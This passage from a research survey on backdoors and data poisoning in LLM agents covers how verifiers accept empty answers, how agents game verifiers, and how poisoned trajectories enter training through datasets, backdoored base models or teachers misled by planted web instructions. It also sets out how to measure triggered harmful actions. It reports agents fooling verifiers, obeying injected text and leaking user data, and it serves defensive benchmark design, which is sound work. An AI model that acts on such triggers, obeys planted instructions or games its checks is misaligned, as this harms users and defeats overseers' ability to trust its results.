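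The formula for $C$ is also useful for measuring attacks on verifier code. Counting altered lines would be misleading, because one line can affect the rewards for thousands of answers. When rewards are 0 or 1, $C$ is the number of rewards that the attacker changed.

### Verifiers that accept empty answers

Some developers use a language model to compare a policy's answer with a reference answer, because it can recognize correct answers worded differently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a weakness in these verifiers when a policy's answers shrank to empty opening phrases and its verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*).

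They then gave a range of verifiers ten nearly empty answers, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase with no solution after it. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted these answers 66% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51%. GPT-4o accepted 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet less than 1%. Larger models weren't always more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%. Training a model to check answers didn't always help either, since one such model accepted a single blank space on 67% of problems from a math test.

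Such a run gets stuck because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If the verifier accepts one nearly empty answer in a group of eight and rejects the rest, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Once all eight are nearly empty and the verifier accepts them all, the rewards no longer change the policy. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten otherwise similar runs collapsed, so a test with a single seed could easily miss the problem.

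Zhao and colleagues retrained two verifiers with 20,000 extra examples of unfinished answers, all labeled incorrect. The smaller verifier agreed closely with human graders and almost never accepted empty answers. The larger one still accepted a single punctuation mark about 5% of the time on open-ended questions. Gupta and Joshi note that this fix has been tested only on fixed answers, not during reinforcement learning, where a policy could find new ways to fool the verifier.

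No attacker planted this weakness, but an attacker who recommends or supplies a verifier could exploit it, and the training records would look the same as after an honest mistake. Benchmark designers therefore need to run a clean version of the same model-based verifier to find out which false acceptances the attacker caused.

### What ground truth requires

Researchers need a trusted second verifier that scores every sampled answer but has no effect on training, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They also need to store each answer with the rewards from both verifiers. Each replication run in that paper used a single NVIDIA T4, an old and fairly cheap GPU, so this kind of experiment needn't be expensive.

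A benchmark should report false acceptances separately for answers with and without the payload, because the total rate of disagreement between the verifiers isn't enough to reveal the poisoning. Suppose a policy writes 8,000 answers on the trigger topic, of which 400 praise Brindle. The altered verifier accepts all 400, but only 100 are correct. If the verifiers agree on everything else, they disagree on 3.75% of answers. That would look normal, because rule-based math checkers typically reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. But the altered verifier accepted all 300 wrong answers that praised Brindle and no other wrong answers.

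The second verifier must also be independent of the first. If it uses the same poisoned answer key, it will repeat the same mistakes. A second judge model may share the first one's weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If the prompts are poisoned instead, even a perfect verifier will agree with every reward, so researchers need a list of the poisoned prompts and a separate check for the payload in the answers.

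The trusted verifier also needs testing. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the verifier for a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. The verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. They first altered reference solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, and checked the results. They then compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 recorded agent runs.

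| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Even so, an agent trained with reinforcement learning learned to fool an early version of Gaia2's verifier. It filled its messages with complicated code-like text, which the language model inside the verifier wrongly accepted. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a style check. The 450 labeled runs came from agents that hadn't trained against the verifier, so high accuracy on them doesn't rule out another such exploit. Researchers should also label answers from late in training.

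Active attempts to cheat can find faults that a fixed test set misses. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 agent tasks and found 22% of them exploitable. They then moved each verifier into a separate workspace that the agent couldn't edit, and had a single model alternate between searching for exploits and repairing them. After every repair, the verifier had to accept known honest solutions, and the task had to remain solvable for a model starting from scratch.

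The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, on 102 tasks.

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts accepted | Successful cheating, code hidden | Successful cheating, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs helped a lot, but a model that could read the verifier's code still cheated successfully in most attempts. Anyone who writes or edits a verifier can also read its code, so hardening a verifier isn't enough to make it trustworthy. The checks on repairs also mattered, since the share of honest attempts accepted fell to 83% when Zeng and colleagues made a single round of repairs without them.

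Once they have a trusted verifier, researchers could test altered verifier code by training three copies of the same policy. The first would use the correct verifier, the second an altered verifier that accepts wrong answers if they praise Brindle on the trigger topic, and the third a verifier that accepts equally many wrong answers on that topic, chosen at random. The starting policy would need to praise Brindle occasionally, because otherwise GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. If only the second policy learned the payload, the pattern of the errors would be responsible, not their number. Five seeds per verifier would make 15 runs. The short GRPO stage in *Agentic Backdoors* took 36 GPU-hours, so 15 runs of that length would take 540 GPU-hours, or about three days on eight GPUs.

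## How does poisoned trajectory data get into an agent?

Poisoned trajectories can reach an agent through a dataset that someone supplies, through a base model that already has a backdoor, or through a tampered website or tool that misleads the model generating them. An attacker may only need to get another model to produce the trajectories the agent will imitate, rather than write the examples themselves as they would for an ordinary text dataset.

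### Learning from a teacher's recordings

Human demonstrations of computer tasks are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and fine-tune a smaller "student" on the recordings. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the teacher, on live and simulated websites, to train students with 4 to 27 billion parameters. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 278,500 web trajectories from about 2,600 domains. Agents built on Google's Gemini models recorded many of them, and a judge model kept the runs that completed their task.

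*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lets a model explore a website, then has a model write an instruction that fits what the explorer did. This method doesn't need a list of tasks.

Suppose a teacher model is buying printer paper, and a shop's page contains an instruction for visiting agents to add a bag of Brindle coffee to the basket. If the teacher obeys, the developer records the trajectory as a successful purchase of printer paper, and a student trained on it also learns to buy Brindle coffee when it sees such a page. The attacker never edited the dataset, and every action in it came from a model the developer trusts.

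### Where the trigger appears and what it changes

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, classified agent backdoors by where the trigger appears and what the backdoor changes. The trigger was either in the user's request or in an observation, such as a page of search results. The backdoor changed either the final outcome or only the intermediate steps. In the paper's example of a backdoor that changed only the steps, the agent always used one particular translation tool but still translated correctly.

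They tested the attacks that change the outcome on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The attacks aimed to make the model favor one brand of sneakers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 requests for sneakers.

| Poisoned trajectories | Trigger in the request | Trigger in an observation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
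| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The study also had an unusually good control, a model trained on 50 harmless trajectories for the same requests as the poisoned ones. In the observation test, the shopping score on sneaker requests was 64.5 for a model trained on the original data and 40.0 for the most heavily poisoned model. The control model scored 54.8, so about 10 of the 24.5 points lost may have had nothing to do with the poison.

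### The tests in *Malice in Agentland*

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested all three routes into an agent. The payload in the main experiments was to send the user's details or goal to an outside server. They used two benchmarks:

- **τ-Bench** has an agent serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline by using tools that read and change a database. The shop test has 115 tasks and the airline test 25, and each model attempted every task three times.
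- **WebArena** has an agent use copies of real kinds of websites in a browser. They used a subset of 165 tasks, with two attempts at each.

The table shows the main results. For the backdoored base model, the poison rate is from the original poisoning, and the training data is the clean data used afterward.

| Route | Benchmark and student | Training data | Poison | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
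| Poisoned dataset | τ-Bench shop, Qwen2.5-3B | 4,000 conversations | 5% | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned dataset | τ-Bench shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 conversations | 5% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| Poisoned dataset | WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | 45,000 steps | 25% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Backdoored base model | τ-Bench airline, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 clean examples | 50% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Misled teacher | τ-Bench shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 conversations | 5% | 43.8% | 100% |
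| Misled teacher | WebArena, Llama-3.1-8B | 54,000 steps | 2.3% | 16.3% | 91.7% |

All the attacks worked, and the safeguards that Boisvert and colleagues tested did not reliably stop them.

The attacks needed few poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned conversations had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, the smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave an ASR of 99%. These counts aren't directly comparable because a τ-Bench sample is a whole conversation, while a WebArena sample is a single observation and action. A benchmark should count both poisoned trajectories and poisoned steps.

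The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs also depends on the trigger. In WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 98% for one trigger but only 8% for another of the same length.

Most of these runs used full fine-tuning, which updates all of the student's weights. PoisonForge's attacks had rarely worked with this method, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to agents in general.

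Boisvert and colleagues write that poisoned models consistently matched clean ones in task success, but on τ-Bench all six models trained on poisoned datasets did worse than their clean counterparts, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The clean models completed 36.8% of tasks at 3 billion parameters and 41.7% at 7 billion. Most of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that poisoning may reduce task success. The results tables have no clean counterpart for WebArena. As a rough guide, Murty and colleagues' clean training brought Llama-3.1-8B to just over 16% on the full WebArena, about the same as the poisoned model's score on the subset.

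The paper's margins of error cover only chance variation in one trained model's test attempts. In another training run, the jump from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 conversations might come at a different point. Repeating the training would take a lot of compute, since each run took 40 to 48 GPU-hours for τ-Bench and 120 to 160 for WebArena.

Some backdoors also worked outside the setting where the model learned them. With 5% of the shop data poisoned, the ASR on airline tasks was 82% for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

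For the backdoored base model, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned students again on clean data. On τ-Bench, the ASR stayed above 90% even after 5,000 clean examples, and on WebArena it stayed at 100%. But half of the τ-Bench data used to plant the backdoor was poisoned, and the full clean fine-tuning used a tenth of the original learning rate. A backdoor from 100 poisoned conversations might be easier to remove. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes poisoned web text as another possible origin for such a base model.

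### Poisoning the environment

In the misled-teacher experiments, the attacker controlled only a tool's output or part of a web page, and used planted text to tell the teacher to leak the user's information. For WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues followed the *NNetNav* method, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explore the sites, write the instructions and filter the results. After filtering, the dataset still contained 1,242 poisoned steps.

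They then tested the students with the same planted text in their context. This test alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a backdoor or the students were already vulnerable to prompt injection. In a check before fine-tuning, the planted text worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 100% and 92%, so it probably made the students more likely to follow the text.

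Two more controls would show how much the poison contributed. The first is a student fine-tuned on traces from a clean environment. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 0.6% of WebArena tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions, and ordinary training could improve both abilities. The second is a harmless trigger without the attacker's instructions. The threat model treats the trigger and the instructions as separate, but the experiments used the instructions as the trigger.

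The poison budget for this attack should start with how often the teacher encounters altered content in its environment. Suppose a teacher encounters an altered page in 5% of its runs and obeys it in 60% of those, and 80% of the resulting runs pass the filters. Then 2.4% of all runs become poisoned training data. A benchmark should report each of these rates, because a different teacher could produce a very different result. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites a test in which simple planted instructions diverted web agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

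### Why outcome rewards leave the backdoor in place

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would remove the backdoor. They took the 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench model trained on 5% poisoned data and trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding only completed tasks.

| Training | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning only | 35.4% | 99.7% |
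| One pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The benchmark introduced in *τ-bench* (2024) bases its reward on whether the final database is correct and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. Sending a customer's address to an outside server affects neither. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, four succeed, and two of those four also leak the address. All four earn the same reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.00 and reinforces the leak as strongly as the steps that completed the task.

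That can't be the whole explanation here, because the trigger never appeared during GRPO. Without it, the model probably leaked rarely, so even a reward that penalized leaks might not have helped. Separating the two explanations would take four GRPO runs, with and without the trigger in the training tasks, and with and without a penalty for leaks.

An outcome reward can discourage a payload that interferes with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues changed the payload to a visit to the attacker's website, the WebArena agent visited it 69% of the time and completed only 5% of its tasks. GRPO could penalize that behavior only if the trigger appeared in training.

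Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found similar persistence in coding agents. In *Kerkoporta*, they planted backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models and then trained the models briefly with GRPO. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 24.1% to 35.6%, while the ASR went from 94.8% to 96.2%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, neither figure changed by more than a point. These runs had at most 22 training steps, so they provide little evidence about the much longer reinforcement learning that large developers do.

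### What a shared dataset must hold

| Record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Full trajectory | Instructions, tool definitions, every observation and action, and the final state |
| Source of each step | The person, model version, website or tool that produced it, and any later edits |
| Poison marks | Where the trigger enters, which actions are harmful, and which later steps they affect |
| Matched clean version | The same task without the trigger or the payload |

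A backdoor can depend on tool definitions. Syros and colleagues recorded their poisoned trajectories in Claude Code, a program that connects a model to a user's files and tools. The 4-billion-parameter model's ASR was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in a similar program called Pi, and 37% in Codex, where the model has to write commands in a different form.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) is a useful precedent for recording sources. Its agent training examples have permanent identifiers that link them to their source records and to decisions about their quality. The dataset should also record whether someone wrote the instruction before the run or a model wrote it afterward. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025), which converted many datasets into 1.3 million trajectories in a common format, could supply the basic structure, with extra fields for the poison.

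*AgentDrift* labels each of the 71,024 steps in its 12,536 trajectories as benign, the point where planted text enters, hijacked, or a failed injection. The labels can represent an agent that reads the planted text and works normally for a while before obeying it. They also distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that never faced it. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated the trajectories with a single model to train and test detectors, and nobody has yet shown what an agent would learn from them.

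*StepShield* (2026) has 639 matched pairs of rogue and clean coding trajectories in its training set, and marks the step where each pair diverges. Syros and colleagues added a clean counterpart for every poisoned trajectory. They state the poison rate relative to the original clean data, so a rate of "50%" means that a quarter of the full training set is poisoned.

Having matched clean trajectories doesn't replace training a clean model on them for comparison. Syros and colleagues found that task scores fell 5 to 7 points below those of the original models after poisoned fine-tuning. They also cite evidence that clean fine-tuning lowers similar models' scores by about 5 points, so the poison may have caused little of the drop.

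When an altered page misleads a teacher, it is harder to make a pair of trajectories that differ only because of that page, since a second run may take a different path by chance. Researchers should save the environment just before the altered page appears, then continue from that point once with the altered page and once with the original.

A backdoor can pass from a teacher model to a student through the teacher's probabilities, so even a complete record of the text may not reveal it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that students inherited a teacher's backdoor even after the researchers removed every harmful response. A benchmark for this route would have to store the teacher's weights or its probabilities.

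### Where replay will fail

Stored trajectories will still be usable for training years from now, but testing the trained agent requires a working environment. Live websites and services are the least reliable environments. *StableToolBench* (2024) found that only 44.4% of calls to the online tools in ToolBench still worked. Yang, Bi and colleagues had taken their translation tasks from ToolBench. *Back to Basics* (2026) cut WebVoyager, a test on live websites, from 643 tasks to 536 because the others were outdated or impossible to complete from the network it used. It also moved the dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years.

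*PersonaTrail* (2026) checks whether live tasks still work by replaying recorded actions to see if they reach the same final page. A poisoning benchmark would also need to check that the trigger appears at the right step.

Saved copies of pages solve only part of the problem, because replay covers only what someone captured (*WebAnything*, 2026). A poisoned agent is likely to leave the recorded path when it carries out its payload, which is the most important moment for a benchmark to capture.

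Self-hosted sites are a better choice than recorded ones because they can respond to actions nobody recorded. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) runs 20 web applications in containers and starts each task from a stored state. A poisoning benchmark should archive two sets of containers, one clean and one with the planted text, so that researchers can also collect new trajectories with newer teacher models. The outside server that receives the leaked data should be simulated inside the containers.

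The simulated customers in τ-Bench are another weak point. The original benchmark used a version of GPT-4 to play them, and Boisvert and colleagues used GPT-4o to collect their training conversations. Once a company withdraws such a model, nobody can rerun the same conversations, so a shared benchmark should use an open model and store its weights.

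## How should triggered harmful actions by agents be measured?

The attack success rate (ASR) of an agent backdoor depends on what counts as success. An agent can describe a harmful plan without acting on it, issue a command that the software rejects, or do the harm while telling the user it refused. The best evidence is a check of the environment's state, backed by a log of the agent's steps.

### Four levels of harmful action

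Suppose an office assistant has a backdoor that makes it add a Brindle coffee tasting to the user's calendar whenever a request contains the trigger. An evaluator gives the assistant 200 requests with the trigger and scores each run at four levels. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Evidence | Runs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent states the plan | Its reasoning or reply mentions adding the tasting | 120 | 60% |
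| It emits the command | It calls the calendar tool with the tasting as the event | 100 | 50% |
| The software executes the command | The tool's log shows that it accepted the call | 80 | 40% |
| The environment changes | The tasting appears on the calendar | 70 | 35% |

The calendar program rejects 20 of the commands because the date is in the wrong format. It accepts another 10 but saves nothing because the time slot is full. A paper could report any of the four percentages as its ASR.

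The levels aren't always nested, because an agent can act without mentioning it. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in plain chat, then gave them matched requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The second set of prompts also named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that declined a request after issuing the call, and reports a mismatch rate of 33.6% across seven models. Neither study involved backdoors, but both show why an evaluator can't rely on an agent's text.

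Commands are easier to score. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a program can check directly whether a model called a particular function. Rules for spotting unsafe calls still need testing on harmless runs. Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 20 such rules, which flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model. With rules like these, a backdoor that never fires by mistake could appear to have a false trigger rate of 2%.

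Many attacks also fail after the agent has started to follow them. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on nine simulated sites with planted content. Agents clicked on planted pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker's goal was in place at the end of only 17.1%. One program checks the user's task, a second checks the attacker's goal, and a third checks whether a harmful change has disappeared by the end of the run. The attacker's goal must also be false at the start, so that an event already on the calendar, for example, can't count as a success. The attacks were mostly prompt injections, but the same scoring would work for backdoors.

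The third check matters because some harm is permanent. If the agent adds the tasting in 70 runs and later deletes it in 10 of them, the ASR is 35% or 30%, depending on whether the evaluator checks before or after the deletions. A benchmark should report both figures, because the lower one would be misleading if the calendar program had already emailed invitations to the user's colleagues.

The false trigger rate also depends on the level of measurement. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, fine-tuned four models with a backdoor whose payload takes several sessions to complete. Without the trigger, one model took at least one step of the attack in 7.3% of test episodes but attempted the final step in only 0.3%.

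### What BackdoorAgent measures

*BackdoorAgent*, published in ACL Findings in 2026, divides an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. It covers four applications and includes seven published attacks, of which two target planning, three target memory and two target tools. It logs the full trajectory of each run, so researchers can see where a trigger entered and what happened afterward.

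| Application | Check on the user's task | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The answer matches the correct one | A chosen wrong answer |
| Coding | The code runs or passes its tests | A destructive operation, such as deleting a database |
| Web browsing | The site ends in the right state | A wrong selection or purchase |
| Driving | The agent reaches its goal and follows safety rules | A dangerous action, such as a sudden stop |

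The abstract's "trigger persistence" figures for GPT-based agents are average attack success rates (ASRs) and don't measure how many steps a trigger survived. They are 43.58% for attacks on planning, 77.97% for attacks on memory and 60.28% for attacks on tools. The paper's breakdown by model family labels them as average ASRs, and averaging the ASRs of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on question answering, coding and driving gives exactly the same numbers.

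The averages also leave out web browsing, where no attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 9% of the time. Including those results would lower the three figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The tool figure combines two attacks with average ASRs of 88% and 33%.

The question-answering results in *BackdoorAgent* don't fit its definitions of ASR and accuracy. Under one memory attack, GPT-4o-mini had an ASR of 91.3% and an accuracy of 56.3%. *BackdoorAgent* defines both rates over the same triggered runs, and the attacker wants a wrong answer, so accuracy should have been at most 8.7%. Either the ASR measures success at a step before the final answer, or the two rates come from different runs.

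*BackdoorAgent* reports no false trigger rate. In the driving task, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 39.5% of runs without an attack, so it may sometimes have stopped suddenly without a trigger.

Most of the attacks alter a component while the agent runs, so the results are weak evidence about poisoned training. One of the seven, *BadAgent* (2024), originally fine-tuned models on poisoned data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), *BadAgent*'s main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, and the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. *BackdoorAgent* instead puts the trigger into the agent's planning during a run, and its success rates for this attack range from 7% to 27%. The models and tasks also differ, but the main difference is that the original tested whether training had planted a behavior, while *BackdoorAgent*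 tests whether a model follows a corrupted plan.

### Why does the same attack succeed on one model and fail on another?

In *BackdoorAgent*'s web-browsing tests, some attacks worked almost every time on one model and never on another. The table shows the ASR for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain (planning) | 97.4% | 98.7% | 0% | 0% |
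| PoisonedRAG (memory) | 0% | 95.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentPoison (memory) | 0% | 86.7% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| AdvAgent (tools) | 0% | 5.3% | 2.5% | 13.9% |

All four models completed at least 96% of the tasks when there was no attack, so general skill can't explain these gaps. The models may differ in how readily they follow suspicious instructions. But rates so close to 0% and 100% could also come from the test setup, for example if the trigger never reached some models or the software failed to read their commands. The logged trajectories could show which explanation is right, but the published tables don't break the failures down by step.

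A model may also fail to carry out a payload because it is too difficult. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that an agent may seem to resist an attack only because following it takes too much work, so it adds an easy goal that only requires clicking a link. Evaluators can run a similar check by openly asking the agent to add a coffee tasting to the calendar. If the agent can't, an ASR of 0% is no evidence that it resists the backdoor.

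Some models rarely use tools. In Gupta, Saha and colleagues' tests, the small model Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The share of harmful requests on which it made an unsafe call was therefore also 11%, the lowest of the five models tested. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

In some runs the attack never gets a chance to start, and evaluators should count these separately from runs where the backdoor fails. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) tested backdoors in robots controlled by language models, with 10 trials per scenario. One attack scored 9 out of 10 because in one trial the robot happened to start near the door and left the room before the attack was due to begin.

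An agent that resists attacks through web content can still be vulnerable to attacks through the user's request. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked on planted web content in fewer than 6% of runs, whichever type of content the attacker used. Attacks that added instructions to the user's own request succeeded about a third of the time on both models. A benchmark of agent backdoors should therefore test triggers in requests separately from triggers in observations.

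### When an old trigger fires a new payload

An evaluator who checks only for the original payload can mistake a changed backdoor for a removed one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied this problem in a two-step defense against a suspected backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender first trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

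The experiments used Qwen3-8B on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks, with payloads such as transferring money, deleting a file or creating a calendar event. A program checked the state of the simulated environment to determine whether the harmful action had happened. The metrics were the ASR, the false trigger rate, recognition and utility. Recognition is the share of triggered runs in which the model writes a phrase it learned to produce in response to the trigger. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

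Each of the 115 experiments used a different pairing of original and defensive backdoors. The defensive backdoor didn't work in 15 of them. The table shows what the first step of the defense did to the original backdoor in the other 100.

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model recognized the old trigger but no longer carried out the old payload | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
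| Persisted | 15 |

The abstract's figure of about 56% erased is therefore a share of these 100 experiments, not of all 115. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time. Huang, Puri and colleagues also found that for some "erased" backdoors, the recognition phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still set off the new payload.

Suppose the old payload adds a Brindle tasting to the calendar and the new one deletes a test file. After the first step, invented results might look like this:

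| | Adds the tasting | Deletes the test file |
|---|---|---|
| Old trigger | 0% | 95% |
| New trigger | 0% | 98% |
| No trigger | 0% | 0% |

Plain ASR for the original backdoor is 0% (top left), which makes the defense look perfect. A benchmark should report the whole table whenever a model has had more than one backdoor.

The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. Afterward, the original payload's attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, which were chosen mainly from cases where the original backdoor hadn't persisted at full strength. One version of this training taught the model to name the known trigger and decline to act on it, so the model still recognized the trigger every time, but the ASR fell to zero.

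Recognition is a useful research measure, but it works only in models that researchers have poisoned themselves, because a real attacker has no reason to make a model announce its trigger. The phrase used in the announcement may also have affected the results. Backdoors with the same type of trigger, such as two triggered by different languages, shared a phrase, and six of the eight strong cases of rerouting involved such pairs.

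Utility shows whether the backdoored agent would be worth using. In some settings, the ASR was 100% but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 50% to 69% for the original model. A user would soon abandon such an agent, so its ASR alone would exaggerate the threat.

### How repeated attempts change the figure

Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, because they choose their words and actions partly at random. If the payload appears with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ attempts is

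$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table compares a backdoored agent that carries out the payload on 2% of attempts with a clean twin that does so on 0.1%.

| Attempts | Backdoored agent, at least once | Clean twin, at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 32 | 47.6% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

*When the Manual Lies* (2026), which tests attacks hidden in tool descriptions, runs each case five times and reports the average, so its attack success rates (ASRs) are per attempt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* counts a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload, so its figures can't be compared with per-attempt rates. If attempts are independent, a model with a 2% ASR per attempt would have an ASR of about 48% under the second method.

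The formula can overstate the effect of repetition. If the payload always appears on 2% of requests and never on the rest, 32 attempts per request still give 2%. Real agents fall between this extreme and the formula's prediction. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that, in the work behind NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would already have given 82%, so some attacks must have been much more likely to work than others.

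Benchmarks should always report the rate of harmful actions per attempt. When an attacker could realistically try again, benchmarks should also report how often at least one of several attempts produces the harmful action, and give the clean twin the same number of attempts.

### What zero events in 1,000 trials proves

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 runs without the trigger and never adds the tasting. The false trigger rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a result this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

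$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05, \qquad p\approx 0.3\%$$

At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 300 unauthorized calendar changes. For other large numbers of trials, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

The same reasoning applies to perfect attack scores. A result of 10 out of 10, which is common in *Silent Sabotage*, is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. The banking tests by Huang, Puri and colleagues had only 16 tasks, so a score of 16 out of 16 is consistent with a true rate as low as 83%.

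The bound assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. Repeating a few tasks many times provides less evidence than running the same number of different tasks. The 345 shop runs per model in *Malice in Agentland*, for instance, covered only 115 different tasks. The bound also applies only to the kinds of input the evaluator tried, so it can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

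Tighter bounds take a lot of time. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' tests, one run took an average of 64 to 300 seconds, depending on the model, so 1,000 runs would take 18 to 83 hours one at a time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require about 30,000 runs, or 22 to 104 days, though evaluators could run many in parallel.

### A minimum set of measures

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Harmful change | Share of triggered runs in which the environment changed at any point, and share in which the change remained at the end |
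| Harmful command | Share of triggered runs in which the agent issued the command, whether or not it worked |
| False triggers | The same rates without the trigger |
| Clean twin | All of the above for a model trained without the poison |
| Opportunity | Number of runs in which the trigger reached the model and the payload was possible |
| Utility | Share of user tasks completed, with and without the trigger |
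| Triggers and payloads | The rate for every combination, if the model has had more than one backdoor |
| Sample | Numbers of different tasks, attempts per task and training runs, with 95% intervals |

If a benchmark reports only one headline figure, it should be the trigger effect, calculated from the share of runs in which the environment changed. The command rate is the most important figure to add, because it counts harmful commands even when an unusually strict tool blocks them.

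Single evaluation runs can be misleading even when the model stays the same. Huang, Lu and colleagues ran their full attack method three times against one model and got attack success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. They compared the first of these with single runs of three simplified versions, which scored 12.0%, 11.3% and 10.3%, and concluded that every part of the method helped. But two of the simplified versions scored higher than the full method's worst run, so the evidence for the parts missing from those two versions is weak.

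The payloads should be simulated and harmless. For example, a triggered agent could add a Brindle tasting to a fictional user's calendar. This works well because a program can detect the event, a reset removes it, and a clean agent is very unlikely to add it by chance. The calendar should run in a closed environment that can't send real invitations.

A benchmark should include both a harmless payload, such as adding a calendar event, and one that looks harmful but isn't, such as deleting a decoy file or sending invented personal details to a simulated server. Safety training may make a model less likely to delete files than to add calendar events, so comparing results for the two payloads would show how much of the model's apparent resistance depends on the payload.

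## What would a shared training pipeline have to include?

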